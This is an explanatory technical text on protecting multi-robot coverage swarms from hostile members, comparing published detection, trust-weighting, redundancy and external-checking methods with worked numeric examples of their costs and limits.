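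In an example run from Wenger and colleagues' 2025 study, the other robots stopped using the antagonist's position as soon as the study's detector flagged that robot. One of them moved toward the antagonist's region, and the swarm covered the whole area evenly with one robot fewer. Wenger and colleagues left more advanced countermeasures to future work.

The honest robots must still avoid the suspect's body, so it can keep pushing them by driving at them. The honest robots also have to agree on which robots to ignore. Suppose an antagonist stands at 0.6 between two honest robots, and only the left one ignores it. The honest robots come to rest at about 0.29 and 0.87. The left robot leaves everything beyond 0.58 to the right one, which leaves everything below 0.73 to the antagonist, so no honest robot is responsible for the stretch between 0.58 and 0.73, which includes the antagonist's target.

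Excluding an honest robot by mistake reduces trusted coverage. In the most efficient layout with r = 30 m, about 428 robots cover a square kilometre, ignoring edge effects, and each is the only one watching about 1,850 m². If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, the swarm would lose about 21 robots and nearly 40,000 m² of trusted coverage, or 4% of the area. The owner would need to start with about 451 robots to have 428 left.

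An attacker could cause such mistakes on purpose. False satellite signals can make an honest robot report a sudden jump in position. Spoofing antagonists also report such jumps, so the honest robot's neighbours might ignore it.

### Checking a neighbour's last move

Bartolini and colleagues designed two methods of exclusion to defeat their barrier of captured sensors. Both exploit the fact that a sensor with an uncovered corner in its cell should move toward it, while the sensors in the barrier stand still. In the method called SecureVor, each round goes as follows:

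1. Every sensor broadcasts its position in a signed message.
2. It calculates where each neighbour should have moved in the last round, and permanently ignores any that went elsewhere.
3. It announces which neighbours it will use to compute its own cell, so that others can check its next move.
4. It computes the cell and moves if that would improve coverage.

A hostile sensor might justify standing still by listing a neighbour that doesn't exist. To prevent this, sensors use only neighbours within half their radio range. The sensors checking a list are then within full radio range of every neighbour on it, so they would detect if one were missing. This requires a radio range of more than four times the sensing radius r, or more than 120 m for r = 30 m. The method also needs a separate way to verify positions, such as radar.

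Bartolini and colleagues prove that if a hostile sensor breaks the movement rule in a way that could influence honest sensors, at least one of them will flag it in the next round. In simulations on an 80 by 80 m field, 13 hostile sensors kept the unprotected network from covering more than 60% of the area. With SecureVor, the network covered as much as it would have without an attack. However, the extra messages increased energy use, and when there was no attack, the original method used 43% less energy than SecureVor.

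The other method, Secure Swap Deployment, works with radios that reach only a little over twice the sensing radius. When a sensor's cell becomes fully covered, the sensor sends a neighbour a request to swap places. From the neighbour's old position, it can identify the nearby sensors and calculate where the neighbour should move next. The method also restored full coverage in simulation, with at most about eight swaps per sensor on average, but it took longer to finish. Bartolini and colleagues could not prove that it catches every hostile sensor it encounters.

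They tested both methods only on barriers, but the same checks should work on moles in a swarm whose members move toward uncovered corners. In the ring of 24 citizens, each mole has an uncovered corner 70 m away. With SecureVor's longer radios, the citizens could calculate that the mole ought to move, and the mole couldn't justify staying put by reporting a nonexistent honest robot farther into the hole. A citizen that swapped places with a mole would find the uncovered corner itself.

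A hostile robot that always moves correctly passes both checks. It can't hold a barrier or hide a hole for long, but it can still ignore an intruder in its own cell.

### Giving unreliable robots less ground

A swarm can reduce a robot's responsibility instead of excluding it. Pierson and Schwager (2013), in *Adaptive Inter-Robot Trust for Robust Multi-Robot Sensor Coverage*, give each robot a trust weight wᵢ. A point q belongs to robot i's weighted cell if

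‖q − pᵢ‖² − wᵢ ≤ ‖q − pⱼ‖² − wⱼ for every other robot j

Suppose two robots stand 40 m apart. With equal weights, the border between their cells is 20 m from each. If one robot's weight is 400 m² lower, the border is 15 m from that robot and 25 m from the other, since 15² and 25² differ by 400.

The robots learn the weights as they work. Neighbours compare how well each senses the points on their shared border, and weight shifts from the robot with poorer readings to the other. Pierson and Schwager model the quality of a reading as the sensor's health, a constant, minus the squared distance from the robot to the point. They prove that every robot converges to the centroid of its weighted cell, and that the difference between any two robots' weights converges to the difference in their sensors' health. The final positions are as good as if the robots had known every sensor's health from the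 start.

In one simulation of ten robots, nine had a health of 1 and one had a health of 0.2. The less healthy robot ended up with a smaller region. *Adapting to sensing and actuation variations in multi-robot coverage* (Pierson, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to robots that drive slowly or inaccurately, and tested it on small wheeled robots.

These proofs assume that each robot's health stays constant and that it shares its real readings, so they cover poor equipment but not deceit. A hostile robot with a good camera can share accurate readings for weeks, keep its full weight, and then fail to report an important intruder. It could also exaggerate the quality of its readings. By claiming a health 400 m² better than its neighbour's, it would push the border in the example 5 m outward without moving.

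Even when the antagonist's weight is reduced correctly, it keeps part of the area. Its weight must be at least 0.0225 lower than the others' to bring the point 0.6 on the line back into an honest robot's cell. At exactly that difference, the honest robots rest at 0.15 and 0.45, and the antagonist still holds the 40% of the line beyond 0.6. The honest robots would recover the whole line if they ignored the antagonist.

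### Why discarding extreme values doesn't protect positions

When robots only need to agree on a number, they can limit a malicious robot's influence without identifying it. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) describes a method called W-MSR, in which each robot discards up to F neighbouring values above its own and up to F below, starting with the most extreme. If F is 1 and a robot with the value 5.0 receives 4.8, 4.9, 5.1 and a false value of 90 from its neighbours, it discards 4.8 and 90, so the false value has no effect. The method tolerates up to F malicious robots in the whole network if the network has enough well-placed links, which is hard to check.

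*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) presents a method that needs no extra links because it uses evidence from the radio signals to judge which neighbours to trust. The method also has robots agree on a single number.

Positions are different because the robots in a coverage swarm are supposed to be spread out. In the ring of 24, a citizen's nearest honest neighbours are 26 m away and the mole in front of it is 30 m away, so the mole's position isn't extreme. Each neighbour also closes the robot's cell in its own direction. A robot that discarded a few neighbours as a precaution would open its cell on those sides and report gaps that don't exist, unless other robots also closed the cell there.

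### Counting a point only when several robots claim it

A swarm can guard against hostile robots by covering the area more than once. Suppose each robot claims every point within r of its reported position, and at most f hostile robots can claim any one point. The swarm counts a point as covered only if at least f + 1 distinct robots claim it. At least one of them must be honest, so an honest robot watches every point counted as covered.

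This rule also prevents moles from hiding a hole by silencing the robots at its edge. If honest robots watch any of the area, any ground they all miss must border the sensing disc of at least one of them. Only hostile robots can claim the ground just across that border, and there are at most f of them, so the honest robot counts too few claims and reports a gap, whatever the moles do. That robot needs a radio range of at least 2r to hear every robot that could claim a point on the rim of its disc.

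In the ring of 24, one or two moles claim each stretch of the hole's edge, so f is 2. If the swarm requires three claims, all 24 citizens report the hole. To hide it again, the attacker would have to cover the whole edge three times, which exceeds the assumed limit and takes at least 22 moles instead of eight.

This argument rests only on geometry, and nobody appears to have tested the rule on moles. *Search on a Line by Byzantine Robots* (2016) uses the same counting principle for a search in which up to f robots may lie about finding the target. If more than f robots report the target at the same place, it is there.

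The paper assumes that robots have distinct, unchangeable identities and that every message automatically includes the sender's true location. A coverage swarm needs similar guarantees from its identity controls and position checks, or one robot could supply all f + 1 claims under different names. If the swarm counts identities, moles that share a stolen identity count only once at any point, so the attacker needs at least f + 1 stolen identities to supply all the claims.

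*Secure and Fault-Tolerant Event Boundary Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Ren, Zeng and Lou, 2008) applies a related idea to sensors that map the edge of an event. Several sensors must endorse each claim, and their keys are tied to their locations, so a captured sensor can't impersonate others elsewhere. This would make it harder for moles to reuse identities around a hole, but moving robots would need new keys as they went.

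### Settling conflicting reports

With f + 1 robots watching each point, hostile robots can't fake coverage, but they can still cause doubt. Suppose f is 1 and two robots watch a gate. One reports an intruder and the other doesn't. At least one of them is honest, but the owner can't tell which.

*Search on a Line by Byzantine Robots* shows that 2f robots can never settle such a conflict if f of them lie, because the liars can contradict everything the others report. With 2f + 1 robots, the majority is right. An owner who wants to confirm every sighting on the spot therefore needs three robots covering each point to tolerate one hostile robot there, and five to tolerate two.

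Using spares may require fewer robots. In one of the paper's search plans, one of five robots is a liar. Two robots go left, two go right and one waits at the start. If two robots disagree about a target, one of them must be the liar, so the waiting robot is honest and can go and check. The search takes at most twice as long as with reliable robots. A coverage swarm could similarly keep two layers in place and send spares to any disagreement. But a spare 500 m away would take more than eight minutes to arrive at 1 m/s, and in a large swarm with several hostile robots, the spare might also be hostile.

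### The price of extra layers

In the simplest layout, the owner repeats the single-layer pattern, shifted slightly so that the robots don't collide. Two layers take twice as many robots as one. *A Three-Fold Non-Lattice Covering* (Blundon, 1977) shows that somewhat fewer robots can be enough. For r = 30 m, its pattern for triple coverage places the robots in each layer 54.5 m apart instead of 52 m. Each layer leaves small triangular gaps, which the overlaps of the other layers make up for. The paper also gives results for double and quadruple coverage, which lead to these figures for one square kilometre, again ignoring edge effects.

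| Claims required per point | Hostile claims tolerated per point | Robots in full layers | Robots in the patterns Blundon gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| 2 | 1 | 856 | about 830 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,284 | about 1,170 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,712 | about 1,540 |

The savings are only 3% to 10%, and robots that drift from their ideal positions would use them up. Adding layers also burdens the owner more than the attacker. Requiring two claims instead of one takes about 400 more robots per square kilometre, while the attacker in the ring needs at least 15 moles instead of eight. The owner has to add robots across the whole area, but the attacker needs moles only along the edge of one hole. Extra layers therefore make most sense over small, important places.

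Robots can form the layers themselves. *Higher order mobile coverage control with application to localization* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) adapts Lloyd's algorithm so that the two nearest robots share responsibility for each point. Each robot moves to the centroid of all the ground it is responsible for. *Self-triggered distributed k-order coverage control* (2019) treats the general case of k robots per point. Jiang and colleagues wanted several sensors to locate a target together, but the same rule also limits how much ground an antagonist can take.

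On the line from 0 to 1, four honest robots using this rule settle in two pairs, at 1/4 and 3/4. (Real robots would have to keep a safe distance apart, and the paper discusses collision avoidance.) Suppose one robot from the right-hand pair is an antagonist and parks at 0.6. Its partner stays at 0.75, because it is still responsible for everything from 0.5 to 1. One robot in the left-hand pair stays at 0.25 and the other moves to 0.2. Counting only honest robots, the coverage cost is 0.018. Under the ordinary algorithm, the antagonist would push all three honest robots to its left, the rightmost would stop at 0.43, and the coverage cost would be 0.063. The rule protects the swarm without having to detect the antagonist, but two antagonists could take over a region together.

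### Checks from outside the swarm

An owner may have trusted equipment outside the swarm, such as fixed radio stations called anchors, that can check where robots are. *A Game Theoretical Analysis of Localization Security in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2010) describes verifiable multilateration, in which at least three anchors measure their distances to a device by timing its replies. A dishonest device can delay a reply to appear farther away, but it can't reply early to appear closer. If a device inside a triangle of anchors claims to be somewhere else in the triangle, the false position is closer to at least one anchor, so the device can't fake all three distances.

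The method leaves some devices unclassified even when the measurements are perfect. It would expose the spoofing antagonist, and it could supply the position checks that SecureVor needs. Moles would pass these checks because they report their true positions.

An overhead camera that can see every robot would be more useful against moles. It only has to be sharp enough to locate robots that carry lights or markers, not to spot intruders. The owner could find the middle of the hole in the ring of 24, as with full position reports. Applying the f + 1 rule to the camera's map would also reveal the part of the hole within range of the moles. The owner would depend on the camera, so an attacker might try to blind it or alter its pictures.

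Only unannounced test vehicles, like those in field trials, check whether a robot reports what it senses. A mole that never reports anything fails the first time a test vehicle passes. If a mole ignores half of all targets at random, five visits will expose it 97% of the time, but testing all 428 robots this way would take 2,140 visits. A mole that fails to report only one kind of intruder will pass every test with a vehicle that looks different, so the test vehicle has to resemble what the attacker wants to hide.

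In a swarm with two or more layers, ordinary traffic provides many of these tests with no extra effort. Whenever an animal or a car crosses the area, at least two robots should report it, and the owner can investigate any robot that repeatedly misses what others see.

### Controllers built for other adversaries

Some coverage methods described as resilient are designed for a different kind of attacker. The game-theoretic controller of Zheng and colleagues is meant for intruders outside the swarm. It assumes that information within the swarm is correct, so it gives no protection against moles or antagonists. Even if the swarm and the intruders come to rest, the result is at best a local Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by a small move.

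*On Enhancing Structural Resilience of Multirobot Coverage Control with Bearing Rigidity* deals with robots lost to a fault or a cyberattack. Its robots keep constant bearings to their neighbours, like the joints of a rigid frame, so that they can notice navigation errors. On a plane, such a frame needs at least 2n − 3 links for n robots. Each robot works out in advance which new links to make if it loses a neighbour. In the paper's simulation, eight robots had 13 links, and one robot with four links failed. That left nine links among seven robots, which need 11, so one of the failed robot's neighbours connected to two others. A central computer still has to calculate the cells.

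A mole doesn't trigger this kind of recovery, because it stays in place and seems to work normally. But once the swarm decides to exclude a robot, it can treat that robot as lost and use the prepared links to reconnect the others. The paper guarantees this for one loss at a time and leaves simultaneous losses to future work, so the guarantee wouldn't cover excluding all the moles around a hole at once (eight in the ring of 24).
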